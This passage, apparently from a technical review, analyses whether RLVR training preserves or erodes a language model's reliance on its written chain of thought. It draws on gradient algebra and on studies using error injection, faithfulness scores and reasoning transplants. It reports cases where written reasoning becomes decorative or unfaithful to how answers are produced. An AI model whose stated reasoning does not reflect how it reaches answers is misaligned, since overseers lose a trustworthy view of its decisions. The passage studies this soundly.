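The algebra so far assumes unlimited samples and a reward for correctness alone. Real training differs in several ways, and most of them affect what happens to reasoning that is no longer needed to reach the answer.

With few samples, chance matters a lot. In the two-chain example, the average push towards the better chain equals one standard deviation of the noise after about four responses when the success rates are 0.9 and 0.5, but only after about 980 when they are 0.9 and 0.88. In the second case, a group of 64 responses would mostly reinforce whichever chain happened to lead to more correct answers. Zhou and colleagues prove that computing the answer's probability, instead of sampling the answer, never increases the variance of this noise. In the two-chain example, it would remove all the noise in the reasoning part, because that noise comes entirely from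 sampling the answers.

Even if V is constant, single updates change the probabilities of the reasoning tokens. These changes average to zero, but they do not cancel in any one run, so the wording can drift. A phrase may become common because it often accompanied correct answers in an early batch. A chain may also have been useful at first and then stopped being useful as the direct path improved. In either case, the gradient on the text shrinks towards zero instead of turning negative, so it does not systematically remove the text.

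The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so the answer part of the update can change the reasoning even when the reasoning part is zero. If a model needs written steps on hard problems, training can also lead it to write them on easy problems, where they do nothing. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), which trains without known answers and rewards agreement with the majority, removes the answer tokens from the update. The paper offers a proof that the model can then improve only through its reasoning. That holds for the direct training signal, but updates from the reasoning tokens still change weights that produce answers.

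**The KL penalty.** Many reinforcement learning set-ups subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Suppose that V is fixed and the penalty has coefficient κ. The best distribution over chains is then

π*(c|q) ∝ π_start(c|q) exp(V(q,c)/κ).

Suppose κ = 0.04 and the starting model writes the two chains equally often. If their success rates are 0.9 and 0.5, the optimal policy writes the better chain more than 99.9% of the time. If the rates are 0.9 and 0.88, it writes the better chain only 62% of the time. As the reasoning loses its effect on the answer, the penalty pulls the text back towards what the starting model would have written, which is usually a normal-looking chain of thought.

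*Don't Peek at the Answer* includes a lemma showing that if collapsing the reasoning changes a constant fraction of its tokens, the KL divergence grows at least in proportion to the chain's length. That protects long reasoning from disappearing, but it does little to keep the answer dependent on it, because a model can ignore a chain without changing any of its tokens. Raising the success rate after the weaker chain from 0.5 to 0.88 can add as little as 0.33 nats (natural-log units) of KL divergence, however long the chain is, whereas a change of only 0.1 nats per token across a 500-token chain adds 50 nats.

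Many current recipes, including that of Zhou and colleagues, omit this penalty. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) omits it because recent work found its effect on reasoning tasks often negligible or counterproductive. In such runs, unused text persists mainly because nothing removes it.

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) argue in *RAGEN-2* that these extra terms can do harm when the reward signal is weak. They trained agents that act over many turns, and sorted prompts by how much the reward varied between attempts. The task gradient grew with that variance, while the combined gradient from the KL penalty and a bonus for randomness in the output stayed flat, so the extra terms dominated on prompts where the reward varied little. The agents' reasoning drifted towards templates that varied in wording but were much the same for every input, which the team calls template collapse.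 If a model writes the same reasoning whatever the question, the mediated path carries no information about the question, and anything in the answer that is specific to the question has to come through the direct path.

Their explanation fits a bonus for randomness better than it fits the KL penalty. A flat gradient means the penalty pulls about equally hard on every prompt, but it pulls each one towards the starting model's reasoning for that prompt, which need not be a template. Their remedy, training only on the prompts whose rewards vary most, improved both performance and the link between input and reasoning. Still, reward variance is a loose guide to whether the reasoning matters. In the two-chain example, it falls by only half, while the share that comes from the choice of chain falls 400-fold. The filter could easily keep that question, even though the reward now gives almost no information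 about how to reason on it.

A format reward encourages a model to, say, put some reasoning between two tags, regardless of what the reasoning contains. The model then keeps writing reasoning even after its answer has stopped depending on it, and a few empty sentences may be enough to earn the reward.

A length penalty discourages unused text. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and each token subtracts 0.0005, a 200-token chain must raise the success rate by more than 0.1 to increase the expected reward. Training therefore keeps a chain that raises the success rate by 0.4 and removes one that raises it by 0.02, provided that the model sometimes samples a shorter response for the reward to reinforce. The remaining text is more likely to affect the answer. Unlike a reward for correctness alone, the penalty also favors direct answers, so it can reduce both decorative reasoning and reasoning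 that someone might want to read.

### Does the reward favour correct reasoning?

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, give the most developed argument for the preservation view. They divide chains into correct ones, whose steps are accurate and lead to the answer, and incorrect ones. Let p_c be the probability that the model writes a correct chain, α the chance of a correct answer after a correct chain, and β the chance after an incorrect one. Their main assumption, which they call the Logic Prior, is that α > β. For large groups, the average GRPO advantage is then

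- (1 − p_c)(α − β)/σ for correct chains;
- −p_c(α − β)/σ for incorrect chains,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The first is positive and the second negative, so they conclude that training steadily makes correct chains more common.

This is the reasoning part of the gradient with the chains sorted into two groups. With p_c = 0.5, α = 0.9 and β = 0.5, the advantages are +0.44 and −0.44. If β rises to 0.88, they shrink to +0.03 and −0.03, the same 14-fold fall as before. The theorem therefore assumes that answers depend on the quality of the reasoning, and does not show that training preserves that dependence. Its result also applies to group averages, so a flawed chain that usually reaches the right answer can still gain probability.

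Wen and colleagues expect α to rise and β to fall during training, which would widen the gap between them. But β may not fall, because the answer part of the gradient also reinforces correct answers that follow incorrect chains. Their own training run suggests that β can rise. They reproduced DAPO, an open RLVR recipe, on Qwen2.5-32B and had a smaller DeepSeek model judge the reasoning. After 400 steps, the model answered most of the training questions correctly almost every time. On those questions, the share of correct answers that came with sound reasoning had grown, but its median was still only about 0.7.

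Suppose 99% of the answers to such a question are correct and the judge accepts the reasoning behind 70% of them. Then about 30% of all responses reach the correct answer through reasoning that the judge rejects, and at most 1% reach a wrong answer that way. That puts β at 0.97 or higher, leaving almost no gap. The judge also penalized missing steps, so some rejected chains may have been incomplete rather than false, and the answers may have relied on their sound parts. Still, the reward could no longer select for better reasoning on these questions, a limit that Wen and colleagues acknowledge.

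Their other evidence concerns whether RLVR teaches new reasoning or only makes existing reasoning more frequent. The usual measure is Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts gets the correct answer. If C of G sampled responses have a correct answer and D of them have both a correct answer and correct reasoning, then

Pass@K = 1 − (G−C choose K)/(G choose K),

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − (G−D choose K)/(G choose K).

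On the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, the original model caught up with the RLVR-trained one on Pass@K as K grew, but the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K up to 1,024 attempts. With that many attempts, the original model was reaching some of the short numerical answers through bad reasoning, and CoT-Pass@K doesn't count those. The difference was less clear on two easier benchmarks. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the trained model did no better.

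CoT-Pass@K measures correctness, not whether the model relies on its chain of thought. Another of their experiments doesn't measure reliance either. They fine-tuned the original model on chains from successive stages of RLVR. It learned more from later chains, even those in which the judge had found errors, and with chains from the end of training it matched the RLVR-trained model on single attempts. The later chains evidently contained something worth learning, but the model that wrote them might have reached many of the same answers without them.

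Training also does not always make the reasoning more correct. Valmeekam et al. (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, found that GRPO made solutions more accurate without making the reasoning traces more valid. The formula allows for this if invalid traces lead to correct answers about as often as valid ones. The theory of Wen and colleagues thus supports the preservation view as long as bad reasoning leads to worse answers, but it predicts little about training after that point.

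### The task-advantage ratio

Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, apply similar reasoning to single steps. In their model, a chain is a series of choices among fixed operations, called tasks, each of which produces the next token. The task-advantage ratio compares the chance of final success when the model chooses a given task at a given step with the chance when it does not:

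ρ = P(success | task chosen) / P(success | task not chosen).

They prove that the expected change in the task's logit is proportional to

P(task chosen | success) × (1 − P(task chosen)) × (1 − 1/ρ).

Training reinforces the task if ρ is above 1 and suppresses it if ρ is below 1. At exactly 1, the expected update is zero. If we treat the two chains in the earlier example as two tasks, ρ falls from 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 to 0.9/0.88 = 1.02, and the update shrinks about 25-fold. The update shrinks more than in the other two calculations because this model trains only on successful responses, which in effect divides the gradient by the success rate.

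Training finds the correct chain in a number of updates that grows with the square of the chain's length if, at every step, the correct task's ratio exceeds 1 by a fixed margin and every other task's ratio is below 1. Barzilai and colleagues show where such a margin might come from. If λ is the chance of still succeeding after one wrong step, the margin is at least (1 − λ)/λ for the step where λ is largest. With λ = 0.5 the guaranteed margin is 1, and with λ = 0.98 it is about 0.02. A model that can recover from its mistakes, or answer without its steps, has a λ near 1, so the reward has little influence over which steps it writes.

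However, the training signal can also be weak when the reasoning is indispensable. In their parity problem, a model scans d bits and must work out which of them to multiply together. Choosing correctly at one position helps only if all the other choices are correct too, and any wrong combination still succeeds half the time. If the model starts by choosing at random, the margin is 1/2^(d−1), or about two in a million for 20 bits, so good and bad steps earn almost the same reward.

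Training can even move in opposite directions depending on the starting model. In another example, the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model makes two choices, each 1 or 2. Choosing 1 twice always succeeds, choosing 2 twice succeeds only when the prompt is 1, and mixed choices always fail. If the model picks 1 with probability p at each step, a first choice of 1 succeeds with probability p and a first choice of 2 with probability (1 − p)/2. These are equal at p = 1/3. A model that starts with p above 1/3 learns to choose 1 twice and always succeeds. A model that starts below 1/3 learns to choose 2 twice and succeeds half the time, because it picks 1 second so rarely that picking 1 first lowers its average reward.

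Something similar may have happened to the models in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025). A language model judged 80 responses from each model before and after RLVR. The share with no reasoning rose from 27.5% to 96% for a 3-billion-parameter model, while the share with step-by-step reasoning rose from 40% to 97.5% for a 7-billion-parameter model. The judge found errors in 95% of the smaller model's responses from before RLVR and 85% of the larger one's. If the smaller model's derivations hardly ever improved its answers, the reward would not have reinforced them. That is only a guess at the mechanism, because the counts don't include the success rate of each kind of response.

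The proofs assume that training changes only how often the model chooses each task, never what a task does, and that an update at one step does not disturb the others. They also leave out the KL penalty. Real networks violate the first two assumptions, and the first matters most for decorative reasoning. With fixed tasks, a model can switch to an existing direct route to the answer but cannot develop a better one, so the theory leaves out a main cause of erosion. Within those limits, it supports the conditional view, since training on the same reward can strengthen a chain or lead the model to abandon it, depending on the problem and the starting model.

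### The shortcut bound

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the erosion view its most formal support in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*. They suppose that each input contains a causal feature C, the logical structure that determines the answer, and a shortcut feature S, such as a familiar phrasing, that happens to predict the answer in the training data. They also assume that, on the training data, C adds nothing to the prediction of the reward R once S is known (R ⊥ C | S), and that S is much easier to learn than C. Their first theorem states that training on outcomes "admits" a solution whose internal representation Z encodes S and carries no further information about C.

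Let η be the share of possible problems on which the shortcut still works, and δ the minimum loss on the others. The expected loss on new problems is then at least (1 − η)δ. More training data of the same kind doesn't lower this bound, because it leaves η unchanged.

"Admits" means only that such a solution exists. The claim that training favors it depends on the assumption that shortcuts are easier to learn. The paper defines ease by the number of examples needed to learn from a random start, whereas RLVR starts from a model that has already learned a great deal.

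It is also unclear whether S and C correspond to the direct and mediated paths. Both are features of the question, and a model can write out a shortcut in its reasoning. If it applies the wrong rule line by line and gives the result, its reasoning is poor but its answer depends on that reasoning completely. If we instead define S as the direct path and C as the written chain, the first assumption means that V does not depend on c, so the reasoning part of the gradient is zero and the reward is neutral between the two paths. The second assumption would mean that answering directly is easier to learn than using written steps. That looks false on chained arithmetic for the models Kudo and colleagues probed, which could barely work out the answer until they had written the steps.

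Chen and colleagues changed the rules of 472 MATH problems, for instance by putting addition before multiplication, and tested models trained with rewards for either outcomes or individual steps. After outcome training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 79% on the original problems and 44% on the altered ones. After step-level training, it scored 81% and 73%. Outcome-trained models often restated the new rule and then calculated with the old one.

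The paper gives no scores from before training. The shortcut in this test is ordinary arithmetic, which the models learned in pretraining, so the gap may have existed before either reward was applied. In that case, step-level rewards closed the gap and outcome rewards left it in place. The results are good evidence that the two kinds of reward lead to different behaviour, but much weaker evidence that outcome rewards damaged anything. They also measure whether a model follows a new rule, not whether editing its reasoning would change its answer. At most, the theory supports the erosion view for training data on which a direct shortcut works as well as reasoning and is easier to learn.

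## Reinforcement learning on tasks that can be answered without reasoning

A final-answer reward does not favour useful reasoning over filler if the model's accuracy is the same whatever it writes before answering. To see how often this happens, Yu and colleagues trained a small model with RLVR on 40 kinds of problem. Before and after training, they measured how much the answer depends on the reasoning (CIR) and whether a reader could follow the reasoning without the question (SR).

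### Forty tasks before and after training

Yu and colleagues chose 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of more than 100 tasks, each with a program that scores answers from 0 to 1. They picked tasks that the starting model, Qwen2.5-3B, sometimes got right, including Caesar ciphers, small sudokus, matrix rotations, letter counting and simple equations. The model could follow instructions but had not been trained with RLVR. For each task, they ran GRPO on 20,000 examples, sampling eight responses per question and allowing up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning.

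CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. On 18 tasks, CIR ended below 0.1. Where CIR ended close to zero, the team concludes that the model had in effect chosen its answer before it started writing.

CIR fell on 19 of 40 tasks, which is about what we would expect if RLVR were equally likely to raise or lower it. This is evidence against both a general loss of reliance and a general gain. The team reports repeat runs with different random seeds only for another experiment, so a small change on any one task could be due to chance. The proportions also depend on the choice of tasks, and the team probably excluded many that require long written solutions when it left out problems the model almost never solved.

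The starting values partly predicted the final ones. The rank correlation between them, which is 1 if the tasks keep the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated, was 0.40 for CIR (p = 0.01) and 0.62 for SR (p < 0.00001). Tasks that started low on both measures rarely improved. Squaring the correlations suggests that the starting order explains about 16% of the variation in the final order for CIR and 38% for SR. Training therefore changed CIR a good deal, although some of the change is probably measurement noise.

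RLVR had opposite effects on CIR and SR in two of the tasks. One question in advanced_geometry asks for the orthocentre of a triangle, the point where its three altitudes meet. After RLVR, the model calculated slopes and line equations and then found where the lines crossed, and both CIR and SR rose. Questions in manipulate_matrix give a small grid of numbers and a list of operations, such as mirroring the grid or deleting a column. Accuracy improved on this task too, but both measures fell as the reasoning turned into a plan that restated the operations in order without showing the grid after any of them.

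The difference may be due to how much calculation each task requires. Most numbers in the final grid are copied from the original, so a model can learn where each one comes from. The coordinates of an orthocentre usually do not appear in the question, and the model has to calculate them in several stages.

However, the geometry example is less reliable than the overall counts. An appendix to the paper states that both measures fell on advanced_geometry for the same model, Qwen2.5-3B, and quotes reasoning that shrank from an explanation of altitudes to an instruction to use the formula. That appendix mainly covers three other models, so naming Qwen2.5-3B there may be a mistake.

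Longer chains probably don't explain most of these falls in CIR, although they can lower it on their own. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a smaller model from the same series, chain length and CIR had a positive correlation of 0.7, and the low values tended to come from very short chains. In one extreme case, Llama 3.2-3B learned to write only the prompt's placeholder text, "reasoning process here", before answering futoshiki, a number puzzle with inequality signs.

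### A model trained to answer directly

To test whether the written reasoning helped, Yu and colleagues also trained a version of Qwen2.5-3B to answer each task directly. They told it not to explain its answers and placed the opening answer tag immediately after the question, so it couldn't reason in writing first. They kept the other training settings the same. If the first model had improved by learning to use its written reasoning, this one should have done worse.

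On tasks where the reasoning model ended with both CIR and SR below 0.15, the direct-answer model did about as well, with final accuracy 0.053 higher on average. On the remaining tasks, the reasoning model's accuracy was 0.18 higher.

This control makes the low CIR values much more convincing. If CIR were low only because the model solved the problem early and then kept checking, removing the reasoning should have reduced its accuracy, but on these tasks it generally did not.

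The 0.18 advantage is harder to interpret. That group includes every task where either measure ended at 0.15 or above, so some of its chains may have been clear to a reader but had little effect on the answer. The team also grouped the tasks by values measured after training, so we can't tell from this comparison whether anyone could have predicted which tasks would benefit from reasoning.

The control shows what a model can learn to answer directly, not what it could already answer directly before training. Qwen2.5-3B made mistakes on all of these tasks before training. Where the two versions performed equally well after training, both had improved, and most of that improvement seems to have been possible without reasoning. Some tasks may therefore have become answerable without reasoning only during training. Testing the starting model without reasoning on each task would have distinguished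 these tasks from those it could already answer directly.

### Do large accuracy gains bring more reliance?

Yu and colleagues report that CIR and SR rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. However, the rank correlation between accuracy gains and CIR gains was 0.17 and not statistically significant (p = 0.31). For SR gains, it was 0.57 (p = 0.0001).

The two findings about CIR are compatible. The 50-point finding concerns whether CIR rose or fell in one group of tasks, while the correlation measures whether larger accuracy gains went with larger CIR gains across all 40. CIR could have risen slightly on every task above the threshold and moved in either direction below it. With 40 tasks, a correlation also has to reach about 0.31 to be significant at the 5% level, so the test could easily have missed a modest relationship.

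Even so, the reported figures limit how large the CIR gains above the threshold could have been. SR fell on 63% of the tasks below the threshold and on only 17 tasks in total, so at most 27 tasks were below the threshold and at least 13 were above it. If exactly 13 were above it, and CIR rose on all 13 by amounts typical of the 21 tasks where it did not fall, the rank correlation would be about 0.46, assuming accuracy gains made no further difference among tasks on the same side of the threshold.

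The actual correlation was much lower. Either many of the increases above the threshold were small, CIR did not rise on some of those tasks, or larger accuracy gains came with smaller CIR gains within the groups. The evidence that very large accuracy gains come with clearer reasoning is therefore strong, but the evidence that they come with greater reliance on it is tentative.

The team also trained on the hardest level of MATH. Accuracy rose from 0.11 to 0.56, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. CIR and SR rose even though the 45-point accuracy gain was just short of the 50-point threshold, so that threshold is better read as a rough description of the ReasoningGym results than as a general rule. This is the paper's clearest case of a final-answer reward increasing reliance on the chain of thought, as the preservation view predicts for problems where written steps help.

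The reasoning could still be wrong after training. In one published example, the task is to find the area of a region that is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5). The trained model wrote a longer and more detailed solution than before, but described a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5. That triangle happens to have the same area as the square, 4.5, so the final answer was correct.

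Among the other models, Qwen2.5-1.5B ended with low CIR and SR on most tasks, and Llama 3.2-3B ended with low scores on some. Qwen2.5-7B's SR generally improved, though its CIR still ended near zero on some tasks. The team had chosen the tasks to suit the 3-billion-parameter model, and the 7-billion-parameter model was already good at many of them, so its results may not mean that larger models keep more useful reasoning. The correlation between CIR and performance was 0.59 in the smallest Qwen model (p = 0.0003) but only 0.22 in the largest (p = 0.26).

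The results do not seem to depend on the exact form of GRPO. When the team trained on five of the tasks with DrGRPO, a modified version of the algorithm, the reasoning was much the same. In three of the four published examples, the models trained with the two algorithms produced identical text.

### Difficulty and injected errors

Whether a model relies on its reasoning may also depend on how hard the task is for it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) investigated this in existing models, without training any. Jia and Mu started with questions that Gemma-2-9B-IT, a Google model, had answered correctly in at least three steps. They altered one step, either early, midway or late in the chain, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. If the model reached a wrong answer, they counted the error as having carried through.

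Errors carried through in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU (a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects), and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks). The model's normal accuracy fell across the same three benchmarks, from 86.5% to 74.8% to 57.9%.

The type of error could have explained some of this pattern. On GSM8K, Jia and Mu had changed numbers and arithmetic operations. On the other two, they had inserted false statements, such as a confident assertion of the wrong answer. To separate error type from difficulty, they tried false statements on GSM8K and numerical errors on harder tasks, including the multistep arithmetic problems in BBH:

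| Errors that carried through | GSM8K | BBH multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical errors | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| False statements | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Both types of error carried through more often on the harder task, by about 61 points for numerical errors and 12 points for false statements. Difficulty therefore matters, but the type of error can matter a great deal too. On the harder task, the rate was 46 points higher for numerical errors than for false statements.

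Jia and Mu give difficulty a much larger role. They fitted a regression to 28,584 continuations and attributed 98.8% of the explained variation to difficulty and 0.8% to error type. However, the regression explained only about 11% of the total variation, according to a rough calculation from the reported rates. Multistep arithmetic also has its own level on the difficulty scale, so the regression attributes the effects of anything else unusual about those problems to difficulty.

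Two other comparisons are better evidence. Each of the five kinds of false statement used on both MMLU and BBH carried through to the answer 12 to 24 percentage points more often on BBH. Within MMLU, where every question has four options, the rate ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts.

The BBH figure is probably too high because the scoring program sometimes marked correct answers as wrong. In a random sample checked by two people, errors carried through in 24% of BBH cases, compared with 44% according to the original labels. The human-checked figures were 15% for MMLU and 0% for GSM8K, so the three datasets stayed in the same order but the gap was smaller.

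Jia and Mu conclude that reasoning is decorative on easy tasks and affects the answer on hard ones. The evidence is weaker for the claim about easy tasks, because after a step is altered, the model can still see the question and redo the calculation in further reasoning. The test would classify this as bypassing the reasoning, even if the answer depended entirely on the new steps. This is a real possibility on GSM8K, where Garcia found that Qwen2.5-3B usually needed a chain of thought.

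The researchers also had trouble distinguishing continuations that bypassed the altered step from those that corrected it. They used a language model to classify the continuations in which the error had not carried through, and it classed between 4% and 89% of them as bypassing the step, depending on how its instructions were worded. The distinction matters for the claim that reasoning on easy tasks is decorative, but not for the finding that errors carry through more often on harder tasks.

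They repeated the experiment on two other models. This table gives the percentage of errors that carried through, with each model's normal accuracy in brackets:

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

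On all three datasets, Llama was less accurate than Gemma and followed errors more often. This supports the idea that how often a model follows errors depends on how hard the task is for that model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was an exception, rarely following errors despite its low accuracy. Jia and Mu describe it as RL-trained and suggest that reinforcement learning taught it to check its work.

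The comparison cannot isolate that cause. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train DeepSeek-R1, but it made this smaller model by fine-tuning a Qwen model on text that R1 generated. The smaller model could have learned the habit of checking from those examples, without any reinforcement learning of its own. It also differs from Gemma and Llama in its architecture and earlier training.

This model's low rates may also reflect where the researchers applied the test. The model writes a long passage of thinking before it presents a solution, and the researchers altered steps in the solution. By then, the model had probably worked out the answer. The low rates may therefore show that it doesn't depend on the written solution, and they are weak evidence of how much it depends on the earlier thinking.

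### Did training make the reasoning unused?

Only the study by Yu and colleagues measures the same model before and after RLVR, so it provides more direct evidence on cause. The correlation between starting and final values suggests that, on some tasks, the reasoning already had little effect on the answer before training and RLVR did not change that. But this cannot explain why CIR fell on 19 tasks, if those falls are real.

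On eight tasks that the team selected because CIR and SR ended near zero, CIR fell from only about 0.1 to about 0.05, and SR fell from about 0.2 to below 0.1. Selecting tasks by their low final values makes a decline more likely even if training has no average effect. The models also relied little on their reasoning at the start, so these declines are weaker evidence for the erosion view than a fall on a task where the reasoning had clearly been producing the answer.

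The model's initial reliance on its reasoning may not have been useful. CIR measures the model's confidence in its answer, even when the answer is wrong, so an untrained model could have a high CIR because it wrote a bad plan and followed it to a wrong answer. If training then taught it to answer correctly without the plan, CIR would fall because the model had stopped following bad reasoning. The direct-answer control fits this explanation, because reasoning gave no accuracy advantage on the tasks where CIR and SR ended low.

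However, better reasoning was possible on at least some of those tasks. When the team first fine-tuned the model on 64 or 512 worked explanations, RLVR on the eight tasks ended with higher accuracy and much higher CIR and SR. With the reward alone, the model had become better at answering directly but had not learned to write these more useful solutions. This favours the conditional view over the strongest version of the preservation view, although longer training might have produced a different result.

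If models follow their reasoning less on tasks they find easy, as the work on difficulty suggests, then any training that makes a task easier might reduce reliance on reasoning, whatever the reward. Larger accuracy gains should then come with larger falls in CIR. Yu and colleagues instead found a weak positive correlation between changes in accuracy and changes in CIR, and both rose sharply on the hardest MATH problems. A pattern across tasks for a fixed model therefore does not necessarily predict what happens when training improves the model on one task. The two studies also differ in what they tested, since one tested whether a model needs its reasoning and the other tested whether it follows an error in that reasoning.

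On this evidence, RLVR often improved direct answering without strengthening weak reasoning, and it probably further reduced models' reliance on reasoning on some tasks. The results do not show that it made a model stop using reasoning it had needed to perform well.

### The claim of a 10-to-14-point fall

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) cites a broader claim, that RLVR lowers faithfulness by 10 to 14 points, and takes this to mean that rewarding correctness encourages unfaithful reasoning. The figure comes from *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026), which tested two model families at different stages of training.

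Han and colleagues started each model's thinking with a flawed argument for a particular wrong answer and let the model continue. They counted its reasoning as faithful only if three conditions held. The model's normal response had to be consistent from reasoning to answer. The response with the planted argument also had to be consistent, unless the model openly identified a flaw when it changed direction. Finally, the planted argument had to change the conclusion of either the reasoning or the answer. These were the percentages of cases that met all three conditions:

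| Training | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.33 | 65.87 |
| SFT only | 60.05 | 61.38 |
| RL only | 58.74 | not tested |
| SFT followed by RL | 46.32 | 50.93 |

The claim refers to the fall from the second row to the last, which is 13.73 points for MiMo and 10.45 for Olmo, so it describes adding RL to models that had already gone through SFT. When MiMo's developers applied RL directly to the base model, the score fell by only 0.59 points. These comparisons are between publicly released models, which the developers did not design as a controlled test of the reward.

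The score also reflects properties other than reliance. Across the 12 models in the main study, most failures came from inconsistent responses to the planted argument, and a lack of causal influence was a secondary problem. A model would fail if it noticed the flaw and returned to the right answer without saying so. Under the formula, it would also fail if it openly rejected the argument and reached its original conclusion, because neither its reasoning nor its answer would have changed. As with other inserted-error tests, the score could therefore fall after training just because a model had become better at recovering from bad arguments.

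Basu and Chakraborty's own comparisons point the other way. They removed one sentence of reasoning at a time, and answers changed much more often in the models they classed as RL-trained. On GSM8K, removing a sentence changed the answer in 87.5% of tests on OpenAI's o4-mini and 8.8% on GPT-5.4. But the models differ in many other ways, and the group they classed as RL-trained also includes two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1.

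Some of the o4-mini results are also implausible. On a task classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the researchers gave the model the review and one sentence of its earlier reasoning. The model repeated its original answer only 1.6% of the time, whereas random guessing would have matched it about half the time. Most of the replies probably contained no answer that the scoring program could read, which would make the model look far more dependent on each sentence than it was.

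## Better written reasoning and weaker reliance on it

A final-answer reward trains a model to write reasoning and to produce an answer after it. A rise in accuracy could come from either skill. The 40-task experiment by Yu and colleagues measured the two together, so it could not show whether a fall in reliance came from a change in the written reasoning or in how the model used it.

Transplants can separate these. Take one model before and after training, let each version write a chain for the same question, and then let each version answer from both chains. If S(reader, writer) is the score when one version answers from the other's text, then:

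- writing effect = S(reader, trained) − S(reader, untrained), with the reader fixed;
- answering effect = S(trained, writer) − S(untrained, writer), with the chain fixed.

The effect of better chains can be calculated with either the untrained or the trained reader, and the answering effect with chains from either version. If better chains help the untrained reader a lot and the trained reader very little, training has made the answer less sensitive to the quality of the chain. The answering effect includes any improvement in answering directly from the question, because the reader sees the question as well as the chain.

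### Three explanations for better image scores

In *Of Chains and Gains*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used transplants and other interventions to study image quality assessment, in which a model predicts the average rating people gave a picture. They trained the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, with GRPO on KADID-10k, a set of artificially distorted images, or KonIQ-10k, photographs with naturally occurring flaws. One reward depended on whether the predicted score was close enough to the human average, and another on whether the model put pairs of images in the same order as people did. Neither depended on what the model wrote about the image in its reasoning.

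The team proposed three hypotheses to explain the improvement. In a mediated gain, the model writes better reasoning and derives better scores from it. In a direct gain, the model gets better at going from image to score, and it writes the reasoning only because the format requires it. In a joint gain, both paths improve.

They first replaced each chain with one the same model had written about a different image. The table gives rank correlations on KADID-10k, where 1 means two orderings match and 0 means they are unrelated. All the trained models in it learned from that dataset. The filler column comes from a separate test that used filler of the same length as the original chain.

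| Model | Own reasoning | Filler | Another image's reasoning | Correlation with the other image's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, untrained | 0.601 | 0.651 | 0.053 | 0.598 |
| 7B, score reward | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.809 | 0.355 |
| 7B, rank reward | 0.931 | 0.930 | 0.920 | 0.108 |
| 32B, untrained | 0.576 | 0.593 | −0.038 | 0.584 |
| 32B, score reward | 0.819 | 0.806 | 0.393 | 0.667 |

The swap cut the untrained 7B model's correlation by 0.548. Its scores now tracked the quality of the wrong image about as well as they had tracked the right one, so it was in effect scoring the text. The correlation fell by only 0.084 and 0.011 for the two trained 7B models. It fell by 0.426 for the trained 32B model, which still followed the text more than the image. Results on KonIQ-10k were similar. The correlation there fell by 0.683 for the untrained 7B model and by 0.039 and 0.004 for the two trained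 on that dataset.

The text kept some influence even at 7B. After the swap, 85% of the scores from the model trained with the score reward moved towards the other image's quality, compared with 71% for the untrained model. Most of these shifts must have been small, because they barely changed the order of the images.

The untrained 7B model did slightly better with filler than with its own reasoning, so it did not need that reasoning even before training. The large fall in reliance, on a task where the answer used to follow the text, is therefore less clear evidence for the erosion view than it appears. Training greatly improved the model's ability to answer directly, raising its correlation with filler from 0.651 to 0.893. It also greatly weakened the model's tendency to follow text that conflicted with the image. On this task the reasoning was already decorative in the sense that the model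 could do without it. At 7B it also became more decorative in a second sense, because changing it changed the answer less.

### Why better reasoning can matter less to its author

The transplants used chains that the trained and untrained models had written about the same image. These are the rank correlations on KADID-10k:

| Who scores, and from whose reasoning | 7B, score reward | 7B, rank reward | 32B, score reward |
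|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, own reasoning | 0.601 | 0.601 | 0.576 |
| Untrained model, trained model's reasoning | 0.876 | 0.861 | 0.792 |
| Trained model, untrained model's reasoning | 0.879 | 0.909 | 0.659 |
| Trained model, own reasoning | 0.893 | 0.931 | 0.819 |

Training with the score reward raised the 7B model's correlation by 0.292. Giving the untrained model the better reasoning raised it by 0.275, and training the model but giving it the old reasoning raised it by 0.278. Once the model was trained, switching from the old reasoning to the better reasoning added only 0.014. Since either change alone produced nearly the whole gain, the results don't fit a gain that came purely through the reasoning or one that was purely direct, and Li and colleagues conclude that the gain was joint.

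Training may make the model better at detecting blur and compression damage. It could then describe those flaws more accurately in its reasoning, yet rely less on the description, because the image is still in its input and it can detect the flaws directly when it gives the score. The untrained model detects less on its own but can still use a good description.

A simple calculation shows why a final-answer reward might favour this. Suppose a score is a weighted average of two estimates with independent errors, one taken from the text and one from the image. The most accurate weighting gives the text a share of

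v_image / (v_text + v_image),

where each v is the variance of that estimate's error. If training halves v_text from 1 to 0.5 and cuts v_image from 4 to 0.25, the text becomes more accurate but its best share falls from 0.80 to 0.33. The untrained 7B model probably gave its text more weight than this rule would, since removing the text improved its scores.

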